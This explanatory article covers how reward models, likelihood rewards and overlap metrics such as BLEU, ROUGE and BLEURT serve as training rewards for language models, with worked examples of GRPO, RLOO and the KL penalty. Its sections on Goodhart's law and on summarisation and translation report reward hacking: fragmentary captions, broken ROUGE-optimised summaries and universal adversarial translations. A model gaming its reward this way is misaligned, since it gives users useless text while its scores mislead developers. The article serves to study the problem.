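# Reward models, reference likelihood and text-overlap metrics as training rewards for language models

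## What a reward is and why some tasks have no automatic check

Reinforcement learning trains a language model in rounds. In each round, the model writes several outputs for one prompt, some procedure gives each output a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more likely. In mathematics and programming, a few lines of code can often compute the reward by comparing an answer with a known one or by running a test. For most of what people ask language models to write, such as summaries, translations and advice, no program can check whether the output is right, so developers who want to use reinforcement learning on these tasks have to score outputs some other way.

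Researchers have tried three main substitutes for an automatic check. A reward model is a second neural network that learns to score outputs from choices that people or another AI made between pairs of them. A likelihood reward is based on the probability that the model being trained assigns to a known good answer. An overlap metric counts the word sequences that an output shares with a known good answer. All three return a number for any text, including bad text.

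### The training loop

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far, and the software draws the next token from that distribution. The probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a *policy*, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in a given situation, and the prompt is the situation. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argues for treating the complete output as a single action, because only the finished text receives a score. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026), the drawback is that a single score is a sparse signal, which doesn't show which parts of a long text deserved the credit.

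A raw score is also hard to interpret. A score of 7 is good if most outputs for that prompt get 3, but poor if most get 9. Training algorithms therefore subtract a baseline from each reward, and the difference is the output's *advantage*. The update raises the probability of the output's tokens if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. The size of the advantage determines how strong the update is.

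Two common algorithms in this field compute the baseline from the rewards of several outputs for the same prompt. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, subtracts the group's mean reward from each output's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) subtracts the mean reward of the *other* outputs and does not divide. If four outputs receive rewards of 9, 3, 3 and 1, the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 3.

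| Output | Reward | GRPO advantage | RLOO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | +1.67 | +6.67 |
| B | 3 | −0.33 | −1.33 |
| C | 3 | −0.33 | −1.33 |
| D | 1 | −1.00 | −4.00 |

The update makes A more likely and the others less likely, with D reduced the most. B and C may be decent answers, but they lose probability because A scored higher. Adding 100 to every reward would leave both columns unchanged. If all four rewards were equal, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the prompt. So for these algorithms, a scoring procedure matters only in how it orders and spaces outputs for the same prompt.

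Because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, rewards of 4.05, 3.99, 3.99 and 3.97 would produce exactly the same GRPO column as in the table, although the four outputs are nearly tied. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook still under revision, describes a variant that drops the division for a related reason, which is that dividing gives extra weight to questions the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. The textbook shows that this variant equals RLOO up to a constant factor. A small spread in the results of a binary check still reflects real successes and failures, but a small spread in a substitute score may be noise, which the division then scales up as if it were a real difference.

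GRPO and RLOO need less computation than the method they replaced, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which early systems such as the first ChatGPT used. PPO usually trains an additional network, often as large as the policy, to predict the reward and serve as the baseline. In 2024 Ahmadian and colleagues found that plain REINFORCE, the simple algorithm RLOO builds on, beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate across their models and datasets, and that RLOO did better than the established alternatives they tried. GRPO works with any numerical reward, whatever its source. Developers used it to train DeepSeek-R1 and many of the reasoning models that followed in 2025, but it was first used with a learned reward model. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 outputs for each mathematics question and scored them with that model, and accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose from 46.8% to 51.7%.

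### The penalty for drifting

Maximising reward alone usually goes wrong when the reward is imperfect. Ahmadian and colleagues note that, without a restraint, training against a reward model degrades the coherence of the text. The standard remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from the *starting policy*, the model as it was before reinforcement learning began. Training then maximises

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

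where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β is a coefficient that the developer chooses. To estimate it, one takes outputs from the current policy and averages the natural logarithm of a ratio: the probability of the output now, divided by its probability at the start. The unit is the nat. An output that has become twenty times as likely contributes about 3 nats. At *DeepSeekMath*'s setting of β = 0.04, that costs 0.12 of reward.

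The tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact solution to the objective, in which the best policy multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(reward / β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If two outputs start equally likely and their rewards differ by one point, the better-scored output ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other with β = 1, about 7.4 times with β = 0.5, and about 22,000 times with β = 0.1. A small β therefore means trusting the score a great deal. An output that starts with zero probability stays at zero, so training under this objective only reweights what the model could already write.

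RLOO subtracts the penalty from the reward, while GRPO adds it to the loss as a separate term. Lambert reports that penalties have become less common with the move to automatically checked rewards, and that many training set-ups for reasoning models switch them off. Leaving out the penalty is sensible when the score is hard to exploit, but it is a poor choice for the substitute rewards because the penalty guards against their flaws.

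### Tasks with a check and tasks without one

*Binary verification* is an automatic check that returns right or wrong, without anyone having to judge the style of the solution or read the reasoning that led to it. Lambert gives the sum of all primes below 20 as an example. A program extracts the final number from the output and returns 1 if it is 77, the correct total, and 0 otherwise. For code, the check is usually a set of unit tests, which run the program on inputs whose correct results are known. For example, a function for Fibonacci numbers should return 0, 1 and 55 for the inputs 0, 1 and 10.

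Lambert contrasts these with a request to explain opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative one gives up. A grader has to weigh clarity, accuracy, completeness and helpfulness, and thousands of different explanations would be acceptable. The same is true of a summary or a short story. One could perhaps build a checker that returns "acceptable" or "unacceptable", but a capable model would pass on nearly every attempt, and if all four attempts in a group pass, each gets an advantage of zero. Training on such tasks requires a score that distinguishes better answers from good ones.

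Long proofs are a different case, because a proof is either valid or not but can still be hard to check automatically. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, call data unverifiable when no "reasonably simple automatic procedure" can check the answer, and their main example is proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. Two correct proofs may have almost no lines in common, so comparing a proof with a known one doesn't show whether it is valid. If someone writes the proof in a formal language such as Isabelle, a computer can check every step, and the task becomes verifiable. Whether a task is verifiable therefore depends as much on the form of the answer and the available tools as on the subject.

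Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, add that even a sound check captures only a narrow part of quality. An answer can pass the tests and still have the wrong tone, be unsafe or include an explanation the user can't follow. They describe binary verification and human judgement as different statistical problems. Binary verification gives a fairly clean signal, but successes may be rare. Every output can get a score when people judge it, but that score is an estimate from noisy opinions.

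### One prompt, three scores

An example from Zeng and colleagues shows how the substitutes differ. A student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The tutorial's model answer begins: "You can politely acknowledge the delay and provide a reasonable explanation." An answer of this kind, written by a person or a stronger model and used as the standard for others, is a *reference output*. Suppose that the policy produces two answers, both invented here for illustration:

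- Answer 1: Apologise, say what held you up, and promise a new date.
- Answer 2: You can politely deny the delay and provide a false explanation.

An overlap metric counts the words and word sequences each answer shares with the reference. Answer 1 shares three of its eleven words ("you", "and", "a") and none of its ten two-word sequences. Answer 2 shares nine words and six two-word sequences, so it scores higher even though it advises lying. BLEU and ROUGE, the best-known overlap metrics, refine such counts. Learned similarity metrics are meant to compare meaning instead, using a neural network.

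A reward model needs no reference output for the prompt. Its developers collect preference labels in advance, each recording which of two outputs a person or an AI judge preferred, and train a network whose score differences predict those choices. If the people who labelled the data favoured honest advice, Answer 1 should score higher. Liu and colleagues point out that pairwise choices determine only the differences between scores, not their absolute level. This is not a problem for GRPO and RLOO, which discard the absolute level anyway. The labels are expensive. By Lambert's account, OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern for ChatGPT, used about 33,000 prompts to train its reward model. But judging answers is easier than writing them, since people who could not write an ideal answer can often tell which of two is better.

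The likelihood reward scores the policy's reasoning. The policy first writes a chain of thought, which is its working before an answer. The training software then puts the reference output where the policy's own answer would go and calculates the probability the policy assigns to it. In one chain of thought, the policy might note that the professor wants an acknowledgement and a reason; in another, it might dwell on how to avoid the professor. If each of the reference's eleven words has a probability of 0.6 after the first chain of thought and 0.5 after the second, the whole sentence has a probability of about 0.0036 after the first and 0.0005 after the second, so the first gets the higher reward. Answers 1 and 2 play no part in the calculation. Like overlap metrics, this method needs a reference output for every training prompt, but it needs no preference labels or second network.

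A further approach, outside these three, has a language model grade each output against written criteria, or rubrics.

Reference outputs can also be used for training without any scoring. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains the model to predict the reference token by token: given the prompt and "You can politely", it raises the probability of "acknowledge", and so on to the end. The policy samples nothing, so SFT never acts on Answer 1 or Answer 2 directly, and the model gets no indication that one is sound and the other is not. Liu and colleagues see a deeper limit in the data, because qualities such as tone or creativity have no single correct response to imitate. SFT is still closely related to the likelihood reward. Tang and colleagues show that the gradient of their likelihood method reduces to that of SFT when there is no chain of thought. SFT also uses the same data and needs much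 less compute, so it is the natural baseline for any reward that uses a reference output.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as follows: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The law applies to every score in this section. The score that training maximises is the *proxy reward*, and the quality it stands for is the *gold reward*. The two can agree closely on ordinary outputs and still diverge when training maximises the proxy, because a search for the highest score finds both good outputs and outputs whose proxy score is too high.

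The simplest way to apply that pressure is *best-of-n* sampling, which draws n outputs from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Suppose that nine times in ten a policy writes an output with gold reward 5, which the proxy also scores at 5. One time in ten it writes a flawed output with gold reward 2, which the proxy mistakenly scores at 8. On average the proxy is off by only 0.6. With n = 1, expected gold reward is 4.7. With n = 4, a flawed output is drawn and selected 34% of the time, and expected gold reward falls to about 4.0. With n = 16, this happens 81% of the time, and expected gold reward falls to about 2.6. Expected proxy reward rises from 5.3 at n = 1 to 7.4 at n = 16, so a developer tracking only proxy reward would see steady improvement.

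Reinforcement learning applies the same pressure, and the outputs that the proxy has to score also change as the policy changes. Pan and colleagues observe that a reward model must then extrapolate to text increasingly unlike its training data, and Liu and colleagues conclude that accuracy on held-out comparisons cannot by itself guarantee good results after training. Binary verification can also reward a wrong solution. For example, a function that only stores the values 0, 1 and 55 would pass the three Fibonacci tests above. A programmer can catch that function by adding more tests, but nobody can write such tests for good advice.

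## BLEU and ROUGE as rewards in translation and summarisation

Overlap metrics are the oldest of the three substitutes. Kishore Papineni and colleagues introduced BLEU in 2002 to evaluate machine translation, and Chin-Yew Lin introduced ROUGE in 2004 to evaluate summaries. *Beyond BLEU* (2019) traces the practice of training on such metrics to Franz Josef Och, who in 2003 optimised statistical translation systems, the predecessors of neural ones, directly for several evaluation metrics. Between 2015 and 2021 researchers tried the same with neural networks. The networks were tiny by present standards, but these experiments already showed the effects of using reinforcement learning to maximise an imperfect score for text. BLEU has since returned as a reward for modern instruction data.

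### How the two metrics score a text

An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words. BLEU is based on precision, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference output. Plain precision is easy to exploit, because "the the the the the the" gets a perfect single-word score against any reference that contains "the", as most English references do. BLEU therefore *clips* the counts, so that an n-gram counts at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. Against "the cat sat on the mat", which contains "the" twice, the output scores 2/6 instead of 6/6.

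BLEU takes the clipped precision for each length from one word up to N words, usually four, and combines these values in a geometric mean. Precision alone would favour very short outputs, so a brevity penalty (BP) multiplies the result:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

BP is 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference. Otherwise it is exp(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference and c the length of the output.

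ROUGE puts more weight on recall, the share of the reference that appears in the output. ROUGE-N divides the number of matching n-grams by the number of n-grams in the reference. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Papers often report an F1 score for either version. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), so it also penalises padding.

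If the reference is "the cat sat on the mat" and BLEU counts only one- and two-word sequences, "the cat on the mat" scores 0.71. All five of its words match, as do three of its four two-word sequences. The geometric mean of 1 and 0.75 is 0.87, which is multiplied by a brevity penalty of exp(1 − 6/5) = 0.82. "The cat sat on the hat" scores 0.82, because five of its six words and four of its five two-word sequences match, and there is no brevity penalty. The paraphrase "a kitten was sitting on a rug" shares only the word "on" with the reference, so its two-word precision is zero, which makes its score zero.

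| Output | BLEU (one- and two-word) | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-2 F1 | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the cat on the mat | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| the cat sat on the hat | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| a kitten was sitting on a rug | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.15 |

The false sentence scores higher than the clipped but accurate one on BLEU and ROUGE-2, and higher than the accurate paraphrase on every metric. If these were three outputs for one prompt and BLEU were the reward, RLOO would give the false sentence an advantage of about +0.46, the clipped one about +0.30 and the paraphrase about −0.76. Training would make the false sentence more likely and the paraphrase less likely.

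Standard BLEU, which counts matching sequences of up to four words, is harsher still. It gives "the cat on the mat" a score of zero because none of its four-word sequences occurs in the reference, while the false sentence gets 0.76. Such zeros matter little in evaluation, where BLEU pools the counts of a whole test set, but a reward has to score single sentences, so researchers smooth the counts. A common version, BLEU+1, adds one to both the matches and the total for every sequence length above one word, which raises the score of "the cat on the mat" to 0.49. The translation system in *Lexicons and Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (2016), for example, used one minus this smoothed score as the error to minimise.

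### Training on a score that has no gradient

In supervised fine-tuning, the probability that a model gives to the next reference word changes smoothly with the model's parameters, so the training software can compute a gradient, which shows which way to adjust each parameter. BLEU and ROUGE don't provide a useful gradient because they score finished text. A tiny change to the parameters usually leaves every chosen word the same, so the score doesn't change and the gradient is zero almost everywhere. When one word does change to another, the score jumps, and the gradient is undefined at that point.

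Maximising the *expected* score, averaged over all the outputs the model might write, avoids this problem. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, illustrate this with three candidate translations that score 1.0, 0.3 and 0.5. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 has an expected score of 0.50. If training moves the probabilities to 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, the expected score rises to 0.83. The three scores stay fixed, but the average changes smoothly with the probabilities, which do have gradients.

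A real model can write far too many outputs to list, so the average has to come from samples. Policy gradient methods use the fact that the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. It follows that

gradient of expected reward = average over sampled outputs of (reward × gradient of log-probability)

The metric is only a number that multiplies a differentiable term, so any scoring procedure can supply it, including a person's rating. REINFORCE, the algorithm behind RLOO, applies this formula directly.

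Minimum risk training, which Shen and colleagues brought to neural translation, uses samples differently. The software draws up to 100 translations of a sentence, adds the reference, removes duplicates and computes the expected score as if no other translation existed. Each candidate y in this set gets the weight

Q(y) = P(y)^α / Σ P(y′)^α

where P is the model's probability and the sum runs over the set. A small α flattens the differences. With α = 0.005, a common choice, a translation that is a million times as probable as another gets only about 7% more weight. Because the weights must sum to one, candidates can gain only at each other's expense, and the comparison within the set does much the same job as a baseline. Shen and colleagues reported significant improvements over SFT for Chinese–English, English–French and English–German translation, measured by the metrics they had trained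 on.

### MIXER and self-critical training

*Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) describes two problems with SFT. The first is that the model is trained to predict the next word but evaluated with BLEU or ROUGE. The second is *exposure bias*. During training the model always continues a reference text, but in use it continues its own text, including its mistakes, and it has not been trained to recover from them. Reinforcement learning addresses both problems because the model generates its own outputs during training and receives the metric as its reward.

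REINFORCE failed when the team started it from an untrained model, because with a vocabulary of about 10,000 words and sentences of 10 to 30 words, random text almost never gets a useful reward. Their method, MIXER, begins with ordinary SFT and then gradually replaces it with REINFORCE, working backwards from the end of the sentence. For a fifteen-word headline, SFT might first cover the opening twelve words and REINFORCE the last three. In the next stage, SFT covers nine words and REINFORCE six, and this continues until REINFORCE covers the whole headline. A small additional predictor estimates the expected reward, which is used as the baseline.

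On headline writing, ROUGE-2 rose from 13.01 with SFT to 16.22 with MIXER (papers usually multiply these metrics by 100). BLEU rose from 17.74 to 20.73 on German–English translation and from 27.8 to 29.16 on image captions. But the gains depended on which metric was the reward. A headline model trained on BLEU reached 9.32 BLEU, while the one trained on ROUGE scored only 5.80, more than a quarter below SFT's 8.16. This drop suggests that training on ROUGE did not simply produce better headlines.

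A year later, *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues, 2016), from a team at IBM, simplified the baseline. In *self-critical* training, the model writes two captions for each image. It samples one at random and writes the other greedily, always taking the most probable next word. The greedy caption's reward is the baseline, so the sampled caption has to score higher than the one the model would give in use. This baseline doesn't need a second network. The method raised the best result on a public captioning leaderboard from 104.9 to 114.7 on CIDEr, an overlap metric for captions that gives more weight to distinctive n-grams.

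Rennie and colleagues also trained the same captioning model on each of four metrics in turn. The last, METEOR, also matches word stems and synonyms. The first row of the table gives the scores after SFT alone, and the other rows show how much each reward changed them.

| Trained on | CIDEr | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 90.9 | 28.6 | 52.3 | 24.1 |
| CIDEr | +15.4 | +3.3 | +2.0 | +1.4 |
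| BLEU | +3.5 | +4.6 | +1.6 | +0.5 |
| ROUGE-L | +6.8 | +3.0 | +3.1 | +0.4 |
| METEOR | −10.4 | −3.3 | −1.0 | +1.8 |

Each metric was highest in the model trained to maximise it. Training on CIDEr also raised all the other metrics, which suggests that some of the improvement was real. Training on METEOR raised METEOR by 1.8 points, but the other three metrics fell below their SFT values.

The same team encountered an early case of reward hacking. Their first set-up did not count the end of a sentence as a word, and fragments such as "with a" and "and a" produced most of the gains, even though the version of CIDEr they used has safeguards against gaming. The flaw was easy to fix because it was visible and had a single cause. Once they counted the end-of-sentence marker as a word, broken-off captions lost credit and the problem disappeared.

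*A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* (Luo, 2020) replaced the greedy baseline. It sampled five captions for each image and, for each caption, used the mean reward of the other four as the baseline. Andriy Mnih and Danilo Rezende had published this idea in 2016, and RLOO now uses the same calculation. The change improved CIDEr on all four captioning models that Luo tried, from 126.6 to 129.6 on the strongest, and made the updates less noisy.

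### Higher ROUGE, less readable summaries

None of the gains so far show that people would prefer the new outputs. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) tested this by comparing three versions of one model on CNN/Daily Mail, a collection of about 300,000 news articles with short human-written summaries. The first version had only SFT, the second continued from there with self-critical training and ROUGE-L as the reward, and the third maximised a mixture of both objectives. For 100 test articles, five raters scored each summary from 1 to 10 for readability and for relevance, meaning how well it captured the important parts of the article, without knowing which model had produced it.

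| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both mixed | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained on ROUGE alone had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L and the lowest human ratings on both scales. Its typical fault was a string of broken sentences towards the end of a summary. Its summary of an article about the racing driver Jenson Button starts well but breaks down into "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races", followed by stray full stops and single words. That summary has a ROUGE-1 of 50.00, against 41.58 for the SFT version and 44.00 for the mixed one. It scores well because a fragment such as "Lewis Hamilton has" adds matching words if the reference mentions Hamilton, and ROUGE does not penalise unfinished sentences. When Paulus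 and colleagues tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, almost all the summaries ran to the maximum length, often breaking off mid-sentence.

The mixed objective was

loss = γ × (reinforcement learning loss) + (1 − γ) × (SFT loss)

with γ = 0.9984. The share left to SFT looks negligible, but the two losses are on different scales. The reinforcement learning loss multiplies log-probabilities by the difference between two ROUGE scores, which is often small. If a sampled summary beats the greedy one by 0.05, each of its words gets a weight of about 0.05, against 0.0016 for each word of the reference. That is a ratio of about 30 to 1, not 600 to 1. The reinforcement learning updates also change direction from sample to sample, while SFT always pulls towards the reference.

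Paulus and colleagues expected the mixture to help because the SFT loss trains the model to predict each word from the words before it. This loss is a fair proxy for fluency, which ROUGE hardly measures. After "Lewis Hamilton has", nearly all reference summaries continue with a verb or an object, so SFT keeps the probability of a full stop there low. SFT acts like the KL penalty, except that it ties the policy to human-written text instead of to the starting policy. The human ratings fit this explanation, but the mixed model led plain SFT by only about 0.3 points on both scales, and neither scale measured factual accuracy. The mixed model's summary of the Button article describes Button as a team-mate in "the 11 races in Bahrain", which the article does not support.

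Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019) saw the same pattern with a different summariser in *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*. A ROUGE-L reward raised ROUGE-1 from 42.24 to 45.62, but readability, as rated by three people on 50 articles, fell from 7.07 to 2.14. Relevance fell only from 5.82 to 5.48. The summaries tended to begin sensibly and then drift into nonsense. Scialom and colleagues also used a mixed loss, so adding SFT does not reliably protect readability. Changing the reward worked better. They made questions by blanking out names in sentences from the article, measured how well a question-answering system could fill the gaps from the summary alone, and combined this score with ROUGE-L, using weights fitted to human ratings. Readability was then 6.96, about the same as without reinforcement learning, and relevance rose to 6.21.

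### Ranking systems and ranking summaries

In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) explained these results by the difference between comparing systems and comparing single summaries. When averaged over many articles, ROUGE ranks summarisation systems in roughly the order that people do, since much of the error in individual scores cancels out. Reinforcement learning cannot benefit from that averaging, because every update depends on which of several outputs for the same prompt scored higher.

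To measure how well ROUGE does at this level, Böhm and colleagues used existing human ratings of 2,500 summaries, five for each of 500 CNN/Daily Mail articles. Four of the five came from summarisation systems and one was the human-written reference. The rank correlation with the human ratings, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.29 for ROUGE-1, 0.26 for ROUGE-2, 0.27 for ROUGE-L and 0.31 for BLEU with sequences of up to four words. They counted a summary as good if its average rating was at least 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1, and among the two highest for its article. Of the summaries that ROUGE-L classed as good, 39% met this standard, and it missed 57% of the good ones. Most large summarisation datasets have only one reference per article, which makes these metrics less reliable because a good summary may use different words from the reference.

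They then trained a reward model on the same ratings, converted into choices between pairs of summaries. On held-out articles, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.51 with human ratings, and 56% of the summaries it identified as good were good. The model was still far from reliable, but it was accurate enough to change the results of training.

The best-controlled comparison changed only the reward in one summarisation system. The system selects sentences from the article and then rephrases them, and reinforcement learning trains only the selection. Three people rated the summaries of 20 articles on a scale from 1 to 3.

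| Reward | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Human rating | Rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 40.9 | 38.5 | 1.75 | 15% of articles |
| Learned from ratings | 39.2 | 37.5 | 2.20 | 75% of articles |

Training on the learned reward lowered ROUGE but raised the human rating, and the difference was statistically significant despite the small sample. Six of the 20 summaries from the ROUGE-trained version contained redundant sentences, compared with two from the version trained on the learned reward. In a second test on 30 articles, a system that only extracts sentences, trained on the learned reward, averaged 2.52, while two ROUGE-trained systems averaged 2.27 and 1.66. The three systems also differed in other ways, so this test isolates the effect of the reward less well.

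Böhm and colleagues needed only 2,500 ratings, while ordinary summarisers trained on 287,000 pairs of articles and references. Their policy could choose only among sentences that journalists had written, so it could not exploit the reward model with broken or bizarre text. In later work on pairwise preferences, the policy had full control over the wording, and people again compared ROUGE-optimised summaries with ones optimised for a reward model.

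### Did translation models learn from the reward at all?

The summarisation policies followed their reward too closely, whereas in translation researchers disputed whether models learned from the reward at all. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) trained a German–English model with REINFORCE and a BLEU reward, and its BLEU score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every output, the score rose to 30.72.

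A constant reward carries no information about quality, so something else must have caused the second gain. Choshen and colleagues suspected what they called the peakiness effect, in which training concentrates probability on words that were already the most likely. Suppose a model gives one word a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. With a constant reward and no baseline, each update favours whichever word the software drew. Nine times in ten this is the likely word, and its score inside the model rises by 0.1 units. One time in ten it is the other word, and the likely word's score falls by 0.9. The average change is zero. But training visits each context only a few times, so in most contexts only the small increases happen, and the likely word becomes even more probable. This can raise the BLEU score slightly even if the model has learned nothing about translation.

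They also simulated REINFORCE with a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens. Within 100,000 steps, it made the correct word the most likely one only if that word had started in second place. When the real translation model did not rank the correct word first, it ranked it fourth or lower about half the time. They concluded that reinforcement learning was likely to help only where the starting policy was already nearly right.

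Choshen and colleagues proved that minimum risk training does not maximise the expected reward, because it computes the average only within each sampled set. In their counterexample, a model with a single parameter does best when the parameter is 0.25, but minimum risk training settles at about 0.295. This lowers the expected reward only slightly, from 0.563 to 0.560, though they note that other examples could put the two values arbitrarily far apart.

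Two years later, in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) replied that the earlier experiment had left the model little to learn, since the reward came from the kind of text it had already been trained on. They ran German–English training on TED talk transcripts, starting from two policies, one already trained on those talks and one trained on a different collection of texts.

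| Training on TED talks | BLEU, start from TED model | BLEU, start from other texts |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward minus running average | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training | 34.68 | 27.08 |
| SFT on TED references | not run | 29.38 |

On familiar text, no method gained much, and a BLEU reward was hard to tell apart from a constant one, as Choshen and colleagues had found. On unfamiliar text, the BLEU reward clearly improved translation, while the constant reward did not. The constant reward made the model's output distribution peakier than the BLEU reward did, so peakiness cannot account for the improvement. Subtracting a running average of the reward nearly doubled the gain, because the model could then learn to avoid below-average translations as well as repeat good ones.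 This baseline and sampling more randomly both helped move correct words up from the lowest ranks.

Together, the two papers explain when the reward matters. If training uses no baseline and the model has little left to learn, a sharper output distribution can be mistaken for learning from the reward. GRPO and RLOO avoid this problem when the reward is constant, because equal rewards give zero advantages. Minimum risk training did best among the reward-based methods despite the theoretical objection to it.

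Both teams measured success in BLEU, however, so their exchange concerned whether a policy learns to optimise its reward, and left open whether BLEU is worth optimising. SFT on the same TED references also beat every reward-based method by at least 2.3 points. Kiegeland and Kreutzer used BLEU to simulate human feedback for situations where no reference translations exist, and were not trying to beat SFT. BLEU itself cannot be used in those situations because it needs a reference for every sentence, and anyone who has the references can use them for SFT.

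## Learned similarity metrics as rewards

The paraphrase "a kitten was sitting on a rug" has a BLEU score of zero against the reference "the cat sat on the mat". A learned similarity metric can score it higher, using a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text which words and sentences resemble each other. Researchers developed these metrics to evaluate translation systems, and have also used them as rewards, at first for small translation networks and since 2025 for large language models.

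### How the metrics compare meanings

BERTScore represents each word by an embedding, a list of numbers that a pretrained language model computes from the word and its context. It pairs each word with the word in the other text whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to its own, which is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction. Recall is the average similarity over the words of the reference, and precision is the average over the words of the output. The usual score is their F1.

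Suppose the best matches for the kitten sentence have similarities of 1 for "on", 0.9 for "kitten" with "cat" and "sitting" with "sat", 0.8 for "a" with "the" and "rug" with "mat", and 0.6 for "was" with "sat". The sentence then scores 0.85, compared with its ROUGE-1 of 0.15. But the false sentence "the cat sat on the hat" has five exact matches, and if "hat" and "mat" have a similarity of 0.7, it scores 0.95. Partial credit for similar words raises the paraphrase's score, but it also means that a single wrong word lowers a sentence's score only slightly.

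BARTScore gives one of the two texts as input to BART, a pretrained text-generation model, and averages the logarithms of the probabilities that BART assigns to the tokens of the other. The score is −0.69 if every token has a probability of 0.5, and −2.30 if every token has a probability of 0.1. The likelihood reward is a similar calculation, but it uses the policy's own probabilities.

BLEURT and COMET are regression models trained to predict human ratings of translations. BLEURT takes the output and the reference as input, and COMET also takes the source text. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) describes how COMET converts all three texts into embeddings, which a small network turns into a score. Training minimises the mean squared error, so a prediction of 0.7 for a translation that people rated 0.9 has a squared error of 0.04. These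 metrics are similar to reward models, but they learn from ratings of single translations instead of choices between pairs.

Learned metrics should agree with human raters better than word overlap does, because they give credit for synonyms and rephrasings, and because a regression metric can learn which errors people mind most. BLEU counts a wrong article and a missing "not" as one word each. The advantage may not hold on new material, however. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) compared 48 automatic raters on deliberately difficult texts in 16 language pairs. Large language models acting as judges were best at ranking whole systems. But GRPO needs to rank translations of the same passage, and on that task BERTScore and chrF (an overlap metric that counts character sequences) beat the trained metrics that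 had done well in earlier years. The organisers called this surprising and could not fully explain it.

### Training on each metric in turn

In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when a translation model maximises these metrics. They trained small networks with SFT and then with minimum risk training, using one metric at a time and 12 candidate translations per sentence. The experiments covered English–German, English–Chinese and English–Finnish in both directions. The table shows, for English to German, how far each score had moved from its post-SFT value when the optimised metric peaked. UniTE is another regression metric, used here with only the output and the reference as input.

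| Optimised metric | BLEU | BERTScore | BARTScore | BLEURT | COMET | UniTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | +1% | +1% | 0% | +1% | +5% | +4% |
| BARTScore | −100% | −177% | +92% | −80% | −574% | −397% |
| BLEURT | −100% | −107% | −20% | +15% | −435% | −423% |
| COMET | −15% | −3% | −1% | +2% | +13% | +11% |
| UniTE | −32% | −12% | −3% | 0% | +3% | +19% |

A fall of more than 100% means that a positive score became negative. Optimising BLEURT raised the BLEURT score by 15% but reduced BLEU to zero, because the model had largely stopped translating. For 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, it produced the same garbled German hotel review, which praises the location and staff and contains the non-word "hilfehilfsbereit". Another 386 outputs differed from this review by one capital letter, so the two versions made up more than a third of all outputs.

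Yan and colleagues call such a text a *universal adversarial translation*, because it scores well against any reference. BLEURT gave the hotel review 0.87 when the reference was "123", 0.90 when it was the single letter "a", and 0.83 when it was "May the sunshine always be with you." Optimising BARTScore on German-to-English translation produced another kind of universal translation, which repeated the word "Mallorca!" The two most common versions, which differed in length, appeared 141 and 137 times.

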